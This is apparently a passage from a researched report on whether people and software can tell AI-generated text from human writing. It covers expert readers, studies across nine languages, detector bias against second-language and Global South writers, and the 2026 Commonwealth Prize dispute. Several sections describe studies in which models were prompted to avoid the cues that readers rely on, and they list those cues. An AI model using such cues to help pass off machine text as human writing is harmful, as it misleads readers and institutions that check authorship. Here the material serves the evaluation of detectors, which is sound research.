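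A few people are far better at this. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and a model wrote a counterpart to each with the same title and subtitle and a similar length. Readers saw one article at a time, without its title. They judged whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in writing.

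Five people judged the first 60 articles. Four of them did not use language models for writing, although one used them every day for other things. These four labeled 56.7% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones as machine-generated, so they did little better than guessing, though their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right.

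Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth reader. They recruited ten native English speakers who worked in writing or editing, often used language models and had edited their output. All ten took a test of five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. Five passed by getting at least four right, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full set of 60. These four and the fifth reader from the first group became the study's five experts.

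The experts were selected for their accuracy, and six of the ten experienced candidates did not qualify. The study shows that some frequent users are excellent at detecting machine-generated text, but it does not show that frequent use makes people excellent at it. The Czech study found no link between how often people used AI and how well they detected its text, but participants were asked about AI use of any kind, and the texts were much shorter.

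The experts' scores on the first 60 articles partly reflect how the experts were selected. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, because no one had to do well on them to take part. The table shows the percentage of the 30 machine articles in each set that each expert caught, and the percentage of all 150 human articles that each wrongly flagged. In the third set, GPT-4o had paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. In the last set, OpenAI's o1-pro had instructions to avoid the signs the experts said they looked for.

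| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, evading | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| Expert 2 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 12.0 |
| Expert 3 | 86.7 | 100 | 93.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Expert 4 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Expert 5 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 |
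| Majority of the five | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 | 0 |

The majority verdict was wrong about one of 300 articles. Pangram's standard detector at the time caught 98% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. Binoculars caught 67% of the machine articles but almost none of those that o1-pro had written to evade detection.

A good reader can fail suddenly, as Expert 3 did after catching 28 of 30 paraphrased articles. This reader then caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 evasive ones. Expert 3 treated contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used them often. Participants did not learn which answers were wrong, so Expert 3 could not have discovered this problem from experience.

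Expert 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on a list of words that ChatGPT overuses. On the set with Claude's articles, Expert 2 missed a fifth of the machine-generated articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones.

### What the experts looked for

The experts cited vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. They recognised particular words, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas the non-experts suspected any word that seemed fancy. The experts cited sentence structure in 36%, including the pattern "not only … but also" and lists of exactly three items. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do, while the non-experts believed the opposite.

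Other clues required more thought. Quotations in machine articles tended to sound like each other and like the surrounding text. Human journalists repeatedly wrote "says", while models tended to use "notes" or "explains". Only Expert 1 noticed the recurring names Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude.

The same clues also led experts to flag human articles by mistake. When they did, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, usually because a journalist had used a word such as "delve". Human writers also use the words that models overuse, so a reader who relies on a list of those words will suspect people who happen to like them.

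Asking the model to avoid these clues made the articles harder to judge, but the experts as a group could still identify their origin. They were less confident, giving 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating. They still noticed, for example, that the model gave people titles such as "Dr." more often than journalists do.

### Expert readers in nine languages

Experience seems to matter in other languages too. In a 2023 test on answers by GPT-3.5, frequent users of language models scored above 90%, while other people scored 48% in English and 54% in Chinese. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites that test and extends the question to nine languages. Its 19 readers were students and researchers who worked on language models and read texts in their native languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, from which Wang and colleagues conclude that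 machine text is not particularly hard for native experts to detect.

The table gives accuracy for each kind of text. Readers compared texts side by side except in the two tasks marked "single".

| Language | Accuracy (%) | Readers per task | A sign that readers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Tweets (single) 50.1; summaries 82.0; news 92.7 and 100 | 1 | People used religious language more accurately |
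| Chinese | Online answers 98.0–100; school essays 97.0–98.0; government reports 97.2 | 1–5 | People shared personal experience and could be rude |
| English | Summaries of peer reviews 99.8 | 1 | Models used headings such as "Strengths" |
| Hindi | News 85.2 | 1 | People used idioms and Urdu words |
| Italian | News 88.0–100 | 1 | Models always named the city first |
| Japanese | News 86.4 or 62 | 2 | Models used polite verb forms, unusual in news |
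| Kazakh | Wikipedia 79.7 | 2 | Models ended many sentences with the same formal phrase |
| Russian | News 100; academic summaries (single) 80.0 | 1 | People gave exact dates, names and sources |
| Vietnamese | Wikipedia 50.7; news summaries 80.3 | 1 | Journalists wrote longer sentences |

Some differences between human and machine texts appeared in many languages. Human texts contained more names, numbers and places, varied more in length and mood, and referred more naturally to local culture. Machine texts were tidier and more positive, and sometimes slipped into English or another language.

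### Testing the 87.6% figure

The overall average of 87.6% weights all 21 tasks equally, whether they had 100 examples or 1,000. Weighting by the number of examples lowers it to about 85%. For Japanese, the main results list 86.4%, but the detailed description gives 62%. The overall average is correct only if the lower figure is used. With the higher one, it would be 88.8%.

A larger problem is that 16 of the 21 tasks had a single reader. The English result is one student's accuracy on one kind of text, and the Hindi result is another student's, so a difference between the two results could be due to the readers rather than the languages. Where several people did the same task, their scores were close. Five readers of the same Chinese answers all scored 99% or 100%. But they were colleagues in the same field, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other Chinese readers would do.

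Seventeen of the 21 tasks used the easier paired format. Accuracy on these pairs was about 88%, which corresponds to about 80% on single texts in the standard model. Only two tasks used single texts, and their combined accuracy was about 58%.

Most of that shortfall came from the Arabic tweets, which were short and covered four dialects. Two-thirds of them were machine-generated, so labelling every tweet as machine-generated would have scored 67%, well above the reader's actual 50.1%. The reader recognised about 43% of the machine tweets and wrongly flagged about 36% of the human ones, which is only slightly better than guessing. The reader caught just 15% of the GPT-4o tweets in the Levantine dialect. Accuracy was 80% on the Russian academic summaries, which were longer.

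Judging texts one at a time does not always seem to make readers less accurate. In one of the Chinese tasks, three readers looked at 600 pairs of school essays in which either text, both or neither could be human, so they had to classify each essay separately. They got both right 97% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But the machine essays were easy to recognise because they tended to begin with the word "title" and to join their paragraphs with "first", "then" and "finally".

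### Formatting and better prompts

Many of the best results depended on formatting. Chatbots often mark headings and bold type with symbols such as # and **, which remain visible if software doesn't convert them. The Italian reader noticed after two or three examples that the larger models put every headline between double asterisks, and then scored 99.7% and 100% on those models' articles. For one set of Arabic news, the main clue was that each human article was a single block of text, while GPT-4o's had paragraphs. Newspapers print paragraphs, so the human articles had probably lost theirs during collection, and someone reading the newspaper itself could not have used this clue.

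Wang and colleagues tested how much such clues mattered. They asked the readers to write new prompts telling the models to avoid the signs they had noticed, then had the same people judge the new texts in 13 of the tasks. Average accuracy fell to 72.5%. It fell from 92.7% to 52.0% on the Arabic news with the missing paragraphs, from 100% to 66% on another set of Arabic news, and from 85% to 66% on Hindi news. The Chinese answers remained easy to identify, at 94.3%, partly because people on that website wrote from experience and were often unkind.

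Anyone could write such a prompt, but most users would not know what to put in it, whereas the readers had first studied hundreds of examples. The original scores are therefore a better guide to text from people who don't try to hide AI use, and the lower scores to text from people who do.

### Wikipedia and smaller languages

The Vietnamese reader chose correctly in about 304 of 600 pairs of Wikipedia introductions, roughly the rate expected by chance. GPT-4o had instructions to match the length of each human introduction, and Wang and colleagues note that models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia text. Encyclopedia entries also leave little room for anecdotes or opinions, so they lack many of the usual signs of a human author.

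Readers did better on Kazakh Wikipedia, scoring 79.7%, possibly because GPT-4o wrote Kazakh less well. When the readers asked it for more concrete detail, it attributed Stephen King's novel *It* to a well-known Kazakh author and invented parts of the plot. If this explanation is right, human readers may have an advantage in languages that models write poorly, where detectors also tend to have the least training data. But the evidence is one comparison between different readers, and the advantage would shrink as models improved.

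### When a reader's verdict is reliable

The evidence that people can identify machine-generated text is strongest for a group of readers with proven accuracy who judge whole articles independently. On average, the five English experts each caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were machine-generated, one such reader would correctly flag 87 and wrongly flag about 50, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. A majority vote of five would wrongly flag about one human essay in 600 if their mistakes were independent. The experts' majority vote made no errors on 150 human articles, which is consistent with that estimate but also with a rate as high as 2%.

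Such a group is expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for a verdict from all five, and the readers judged 8 to 12 articles an hour. That may be reasonable before making a serious accusation, especially because the readers can explain their verdicts, but not for screening every essay.

Self-assessment is a poor way to choose the readers. In English, the non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts, and the most confident Czech participants did worst until they received feedback. A school could instead test its staff on essays of known origin, as Russell and colleagues tested their candidates. The test essays would have to resemble the work the staff will judge, since none of the five experts showed that they could recognise a machine-generated lab report or a 100-word answer.

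Most public accusations come from people who have never taken such a test. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies Amazon reviews that accuse books of being written by AI, but does not establish whether the reviewers correctly recognised machine text.

The studies of expert readers also tested them on older models than those now in use. Russell and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, the Czech researchers and the news study of April 2026 all used models from 2024 or earlier. The newest was o1-pro, whose text Expert 3 could not reliably identify. No expert in these studies judged text by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 in any language. The tests of language models as detectors found recognisable patterns in those models' text, but a reader who learned to look for "testament" and "delve" may not know them.

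## False accusations against second-language writers

A false positive rate is an average over many writers. A detector with a low average can still wrongly flag one group far more often than another, and people writing in a language other than their first have caused the most concern. In July 2025, the student ombudsman for England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct. Three of them involved international or second-language students, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from a British think tank on higher education. Four selected cases don't show how common such accusations are, but there is an argument for expecting them:

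1. Second-language writers tend to use fewer different words and simpler sentences, so a language model finds their prose more predictable.
2. Detectors treat predictable prose as a sign of machine generation.
3. Detectors therefore wrongly flag second-language writers more often than native ones.

The first premise may be true in one language and false in another. The second depends on how the detector works.

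### The 2023 experiment

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) made the argument widely known in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones.

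At these error rates, a flag is much more likely to be wrong for a TOEFL candidate than for an American student. If 10% of the essays in each group were machine-generated and a detector caught all of them, about 68% of its flags on the American students' essays would be correct, compared with only 15% on the TOEFL candidates' essays.

At least one of the seven detectors flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. A teacher who used a second detector to confirm a flag would often have got the same wrong answer. The 18 essays also had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, as expected if detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine-generated text.

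Liang and colleagues then tested whether rewording the essays would change how often detectors flagged them. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and perplexity rose while the average share flagged fell to about 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, perplexity fell and the share flagged rose from 5% to about 57%.

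The first result is more convincing. A working detector should flag essays more often after a machine has reworded them, but these detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often. In the second result, some of the flags may have been correct, because the simplified essays contained ChatGPT's wording.

To test the first premise further, Liang and colleagues compared the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a machine learning conference whose submission deadline was two months before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity, even among papers with similar review scores. But the difference was only just statistically significant despite the large sample (p = 0.035), which suggests that it was small.

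### Objections and Turnitin's reply

Liang and colleagues call their samples relatively small. The gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, even with groups of this size, but 91 essays from one forum may not represent second-language writing in general.

A more serious problem is that the experiment can't separate the effect of a writer's first language from the effects of age and task. The comparison group was eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old and were not answering TOEFL questions. Exam candidates often prepare for a particular essay format, so native speakers who took the same exam might also have written predictable essays.

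The seven detectors were also early ones. Most relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warn that detectors based on newer models might behave differently. Turnitin, which many universities use, was not among those tested. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), which opposes using detectors in universities, accepted that second-language prose probably has lower perplexity, but found too little evidence so far to say that detectors are biased against it.

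In The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said that the detector should not have this bias because it had learned from writing by English speakers in the US and abroad and by multilingual students. Later that year, *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* (Adamson, 2023) reported the company's own test on a larger collection of longer texts. False positive rates differed significantly between native and second-language writers only in texts shorter than Turnitin's recommended minimum of 300 words.

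This reply is relevant to coursework, because most university essays are longer than 300 words. It also confirms a gap for short answers. But the test came from the company that sells the detector, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove the two rates were equal.

### Whether second-language prose is more predictable

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) tested the first premise in Czech. They compared 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years with 450 by native schoolchildren, matched for length. They also compared 29 essays by proficient second-language writers with 29 by native students aged 16 to 18. To check their method, they applied it to the English essays from the 2023 experiment. The table shows average log-perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text.

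| Essays | Second-language writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English, from the 2023 experiment | 2.50 | 2.99 |
| Czech, main groups | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, advanced groups | 2.97 | 2.85 |

In English, the second-language essays were again more predictable, even though Al Ali and colleagues used a much newer scoring model than GPT-2. In Czech, they were less predictable in the main groups, and the difference between the advanced groups could have been due to chance.

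Al Ali and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. A limited vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but mistakes make it less so, because a language model gives a low probability to a misspelt word or a wrong ending. Czech words change their endings far more than English words do, so learners have more chances to make mistakes. This would also explain why proficient learners of Czech wrote more predictably than the main group. A student's prose could therefore look more machine-like as the student improves.

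The researchers also tested three kinds of detector on the Czech essays and found no systematic bias against second-language writers. One was Plagramme, a commercial detector whose makers gave the researchers access. It flagged two of 100 sampled second-language essays and one of 100 native ones. In the advanced groups, it flagged none of the 29 second-language essays and one of the 29 native ones.

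A classifier that the researchers trained themselves initially seemed biased, flagging 47.6% of the second-language essays but only 28.4% of those by native schoolchildren. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces, invisible characters that prevent a line break between two words. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the classifier flagged 57.6% of the native essays, reversing the gap. A fairness test can go wrong in this way whenever its two groups of texts come from different collections.

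### The same manuscripts before and after editing

One way to avoid mismatched groups is to compare each text with an edited version of itself. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, August 2026) did this with 135,389 documents that non-native writers of English had sent to a professional editing service between 2018 and 2025. Native speakers had corrected the language while keeping the meaning. Just over half of the documents were academic, and another 38% were for admissions. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, which supplied the documents.

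The table shows the percentage of documents that some of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged, using only documents from before 2023.

| Detector | Type | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Statistical | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| LastDE+ | Statistical | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| Binoculars | Statistical | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Trained classifier | 93.1 | 93.9 |
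| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The range from 0% to 100% reflects the choice of thresholds more than second-language writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For a detector based on average log-likelihood, which flagged 99.8% of the originals, this meant flagging every text with a log-perplexity below 5. Al Ali and colleagues used their own scoring model, but every group of human texts they measured, including the native ones, averaged well below 5. A detector with such a threshold would wrongly flag almost everybody.

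The 0.0% for Binoculars is also doubtful. The paper's conversion formula gives a higher AI score to a higher Binoculars ratio, but Hans and colleagues, who built the detector, treat a low ratio as the sign of machine-generated text. Unless Park and colleagues inverted the ratio first, the 0.0% does not measure false positives. Without that inversion, the average score they report would correspond to a ratio of about 0.905, very close to the original threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars used as designed might have flagged a large share of the documents.

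The effect of editing is more informative because both versions of each document went through the same conversion. Editing raised the scores of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ and lowered those of MAGE. More editing usually had a larger effect. MAGE's score fell by an average of 0.03 for the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 for the most edited fifth. The paper's full results give different rates for MAGE in the same period, but they also show a decrease, from 21.9% before editing to 8.9% after.

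The results for Fast-DetectGPT probably differ from those of the 2023 experiment, in which more native-sounding English led to fewer flags, because the texts were changed in different ways. In the 2023 experiment, ChatGPT was told to improve the word choices, which made the essays less predictable. The professional editors hardly changed the variety of words. They corrected errors and awkward phrasing, which probably made the documents more predictable, as the Czech results would suggest.

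The study has no documents by native writers, so it can't show whether any detector flags second-language writers more often. It measures how sensitive detectors are to errors and style in texts by the same people. For a researcher who pays for editing, the same corrections can make a false accusation more likely with one detector and less likely with another.

### English learners and dialects

In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on persuasive essays by American school students, about 4,000 by English learners and 4,000 by others. They also tested the detectors on a language model's rewrite of each essay. All three researchers work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly.

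Basu and colleagues don't state clearly whether recall refers to human or machine texts, but this can be inferred from their figures. For English learners' essays, the detector Desklib has a recall of 0.77 in the table for human texts and 0.99 in the one for machine texts. If these are the shares of each kind that it labelled correctly, then out of 100 human and 100 machine texts, it would label 23 human and 99 machine texts as AI. That would make 81% of its AI labels right, close to the 82% that Basu and colleagues report. Recall in the table for human texts is therefore the share that a detector correctly labelled human, and the rest are false positives.

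| Detector | English learners wrongly flagged (%) | Other students wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 23 | 15 |
| RADAR | 37 | 35 |
| E5-small | 80 | 76 |
| ZipPy | 83 | 77 |

All four detectors flagged English learners more often, but the largest gap was 8 percentage points, far less than the 56 points in the 2023 experiment. Better-matched groups and different detectors may both help explain the smaller gap. None of the four detectors would be suitable for schools, since even the best wrongly flagged 15% of the students who were not English learners.

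In the same study, Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of the human texts in African American English, 74% in Singaporean English and 65% in standard American English. The Singaporean texts were phone messages and the American ones were tweets. Both are much too short for reliable detection, as the 65% for standard English also suggests, and the type of message may explain some of the difference between the rates. E5-small wrongly flagged only 3% of the standard English texts, but it labelled nearly every standard English tweet as human, including practically all of the machine-generated versions.

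### Commercial detectors on second-language writing

Several companies and researchers have tested newer commercial detectors on the TOEFL essays from the 2023 experiment.

| Detector | Date of test | TOEFL essays wrongly flagged (%) | American essays wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven detectors | 2023 | 61.3 | 5.1 |
| GPTZero, updated model | October 2023 | 7.7 | not given |
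| Pangram | 2024 | 0 | not given |
| Plagramme | 2025 | 23.1 | 0 |

The GPTZero figure comes from its competitor Pangram. Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram, write that the figure falls to 1.1%, or one essay, if the label "possible AI content" does not count as a flag. They kept the 91 essays out of Pangram's training data, but anyone developing a detector after 2023 knew about this test and had a reason to do well on it. Even a detector that flags none of the 91 essays could have an actual false positive rate of up to 4%.

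Pangram's larger tests are stronger evidence. It flagged none of 3,907 essays by English learners in American schools and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by university students in Asia, from a collection called ICNALE. *Who Writes What* took its human texts from the same collection and found that a writer's proficiency and language environment consistently affected the accuracy of the detectors it tested. Pangram's low rate suggests that such gaps depend on the detector. But Pangram ran this test itself, in 2024, and has since replaced the model it tested.

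Plagramme's result is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone. Al Ali and colleagues found that it still flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so the original argument doesn't explain this gap. Something else about the TOEFL essays must have triggered the detector. It may not have been that they were written in a second language, since Plagramme flagged only 2% of the second-language Czech essays.

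Some recent publications still report much higher false positive rates. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a review about medical students, reports median rates of 55.7% for non-native and 3.2% for native English speakers across six studies. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times more likely to face a false accusation. These results may be accurate for the detectors in those six studies, but the tests of GPTZero, Pangram and Plagramme show that they do not apply to every detector.

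Direct evidence about the newest detectors is scarce. Pangram 4.1 had no false positives on English text in the November 2026 comparison by Desai and colleagues, but that test was not designed to compare second-language writers with native ones.

### When writers use AI to correct their English

A detector that flags unaided work by native and second-language writers at the same rate can still flag second-language writers more often overall if they are more likely to use AI to correct their language. Suppose 40% of second-language students and 10% of native speakers ask a chatbot to correct the language in essays they wrote themselves, and a detector flags half of the corrected essays and no others. It will flag 20% of the second-language students and 5% of the native speakers. At a school that allows help with language, all of these flags would be false accusations.

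A detector could realistically flag half of the texts that a language model has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any of the originals. After a language model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% after light editing and GPTZero flagged 49%, though some of those authors may already have used AI.

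In 2023, Liang and colleagues pointed out that second-language writers might need AI tools to avoid having their writing mistaken for AI text. With these newer detectors, using AI tools would make an accusation much more likely.

*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (PeerJ Computer Science, 2025) also examined whether detectors treat polished texts differently depending on who wrote the original. It used 72 abstracts from 2021 or earlier, half by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries and half by authors in countries where English is neither official nor widely spoken. ChatGPT and Gemini each produced a more readable version of every abstract.

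GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 72 originals. But it gave a score of 100% AI to 18 of 72 polished non-native abstracts (25%), compared with 8 of 72 polished native ones (11%). Two other detectors, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT, showed little difference between the groups on this measure. On the originals, ZeroGPT wrongly flagged more native than non-native abstracts, while DetectGPT did the reverse.

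GPTZero's gap may have arisen because the chatbots changed more of the wording in the non-native abstracts. If so, the detector was responding to a real difference in the amount of AI text, though the polished abstracts were not entirely AI-generated. The choice of chatbot affected the scores more than the author's group did. GPTZero gave the 100% score to 28% of the abstracts polished by Gemini and 8% of those polished by ChatGPT.

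The evidence for a gap between the groups is limited. Each group had only 36 original abstracts, and each abstract appears twice among the polished texts, so the 72 results per group are not independent. An author's institution is also a poor guide to their first language. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) raise this objection to a similar study, pointing out that many authors at American institutions grew up or trained in non-English-speaking countries. Misclassifying authors mixes the two groups, which usually makes a gap look smaller than it is.

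### Prejudice in human judgements

Replacing software with human readers would not necessarily protect second-language writers. In experiments on online profiles by Jakesch and colleagues, readers were more likely to suspect AI when a profile contained grammatical mistakes, although profiles with mistakes were more likely to have been written by humans. A teacher with the same false belief would tend to suspect students who make more mistakes in English.

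Readers may also respond to who they think the writer is. Basu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues in which a writer's nationality and the style of the text influenced judgements about AI use. People were more likely to suspect Asian and Hispanic writers of using AI when a label identified them as domestic students. Chu and colleagues suggest that racial stereotypes play a part, but Basu and colleagues consider this unproven.

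In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites the survey as a reason to examine bias in detection. These reports can't show whether the difference came from software, teachers' judgement or how often teachers questioned each group's work.

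Chambers and Kelley studied autistic people, another group who have reported false accusations. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they used only the first 300 words of longer posts, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

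The difference is statistically significant but small, and the forum is only a rough guide to whether an author is autistic. Some posts were also recent enough to contain AI text. Perplexity was about the same in both groups, so predictable prose does not explain the difference. The result covers one outdated detector, and Park and colleagues reported that a version of it flagged 93% of their human manuscripts. Either the detector responds very differently to Reddit posts and formal writing, or the two teams applied it differently.

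### Which detectors the argument still fits

The argument that second-language writing gets flagged because it is predictable best fits statistical detectors that rely mainly on raw perplexity. Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, accepts that such detectors tend to flag second-language English, although he has a commercial reason to say this about Pangram's competitors. Writers who use simple vocabulary but make few mistakes are most at risk, since mistakes raise perplexity. The argument does not hold for Czech, and it may not hold for other languages with many word endings.

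The size of the gap depends on the detector's threshold and any other signals it uses, as well as on perplexity. GPTZero uses perplexity, according to Epoch AI, yet its updated model flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, far below the 2023 average. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars adjust for how predictable a passage should be, so low perplexity alone should affect them less, but the editing study can't show whether they treat native and second-language writers equally.

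The second premise need not hold for trained classifiers, because they can learn to recognise machine text without using perplexity. Whether they flag second-language writers more often depends largely on their training data. Pangram's tests suggest that a classifier can avoid the problem almost entirely, but results for Desklib and Plagramme show that a gap can remain. None of these studies tested prompted language models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as detectors on second-language writing.

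A school that tests a detector on its own students' old essays should therefore count the errors for second-language writers separately. It also needs enough of their essays. If only 30 of 300 test essays are theirs, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of their work has about a one in five chance of flagging none of them.

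## Writers and users in the Global South

The Global South, a loose term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia and the Pacific, includes Nigeria, Kenya, India and Trinidad. Many people in these places learn English at an early age, and for some it is their first language. Studies of second-language writers are therefore a poor guide to how detectors classify these people's writing.

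People in the Global South can be harmed in two ways. A novelist in Harare may be falsely accused of using AI, and a fact-checker in Accra may receive a machine-generated message and have no tool that recognises it. Measures against one harm can make the other worse. For example, raising a detector's threshold for flagging text makes a false accusation against the novelist less likely, but lets more machine-generated messages get past the fact-checker.

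### "Delve" and formal English

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham suggested on X that the word "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT. Many Nigerians replied that the word is normal in the formal English they learned at school. "Delve" is still one of the popular signs of AI writing, along with the em dash, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The broader claim is that chatbots write like educated Nigerians, Kenyans or Indians, so readers and detectors will confuse these people's writing with machine-generated text.

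One proposed explanation is that chatbots picked up formal vocabulary from annotators, the people AI companies pay to write sample answers and rate a chatbot's replies. Training makes the chatbot favour the kinds of reply that raters preferred. Companies have hired annotators in Africa and South Asia, where wages are lower, and these workers may have preferred the formal vocabulary they had learned at school.

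The idea that raters' own English led models to favour words like "delve" is plausible but unproven. AI companies rarely publish where their raters live or which words they favoured. OpenAI did use contract workers in Kenya before ChatGPT's release, but their best-known work was labelling violent and abusive text for a filter, which is unlikely to have taught a model to write "delve". Raters anywhere might also prefer formal answers because they seem more thorough.

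Even if the explanation is right, detectors won't necessarily flag Nigerian writers more often. A trained classifier weighs many features of a text, so one word may matter little. The risk is clearer with human readers, since even the experts studied by Russell and colleagues wrongly flagged journalists for using such words.

The claim also differs from the usual argument about second-language writers, because the suspicious feature is elaborate vocabulary rather than simple, predictable prose. Critics sometimes use evidence for one argument to support the other. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) describes detectors as biased against "non-standard" English speakers and links to a Stanford article about the 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. The second-language essays in that experiment came from a Chinese forum, so they aren't evidence of how detectors treat Caribbean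 or African English.

Few studies have directly tested writing from the Global South. Basu and colleagues tested Singaporean English, but only in phone messages. Pangram's own test covered university students in Asia but no African learners. The PeerJ study of polished abstracts excluded countries where English is an official language, such as Nigeria, Kenya and India, from its non-native group.

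Other evidence is anecdotal. The writer Yudhanjaya Wijeratne posted that Pangram sometimes rates South Asian writing as partly AI-generated, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026), a copy of a report by The Independent. He did not say how many texts he had checked. *Investigating Linguistic Biases in AI Detectors against Non-Native English Scholars*, an abstract from 2023, argues that researchers in the Global South lose publications and funding because of biased detectors, but it gives no error rates.

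### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The dispute reached a wide audience in May 2026. The Commonwealth Foundation awards an annual prize for unpublished stories by writers from the 56 Commonwealth countries. The judges chose five regional winners from 7,806 entries, and Granta published the winning stories online on May 12. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer of Indian heritage.

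On May 18, the AI researcher Nabeel Qureshi called the story ChatGPT-generated, citing its repeated "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences and its use of "hums". Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quoted a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, saying the story looked "100% AI generated". Other readers searched Nazir's self-published love poems and LinkedIn posts for reasons to doubt him. Some also dismissed the story as "postcolonial garbage", as Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* (2026) summarized their view. Some insiders were also suspicious. The Global Voices article, which takes a Caribbean perspective, reported that trusted sources thought the accusation might be justified.

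Pangram and Grammarly rated the story 100% AI-generated, while GPTZero classified it as entirely human and QuillBot gave it a 0% likelihood of machine authorship. When The Independent ran the story through Pangram, the analysis cited a list of three smells and the word "stubborn", neither of which is unusual in fiction. Readers also reported that Pangram had flagged all of a story by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and part of one by Sharon Aruparayil of India. Aruparayil denied using AI at any stage and gave the Foundation time-stamped documents.

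Granta had no role in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had asked Claude whether Nazir's story was AI-generated. Claude answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It added that a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land had the kind of odd detail that models seldom produce unprompted. Rausing warned that such a critique might reflect AI bias, and kept the stories online while the Foundation investigated. Granta has since stopped publishing the prize's winners.

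Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was "not naive, but just a few months early", because models released later in 2026 match specialised detectors. Their results support the method in general, but they can't validate an earlier model's answer to a simpler question, and they include no error rates for Caribbean fiction.

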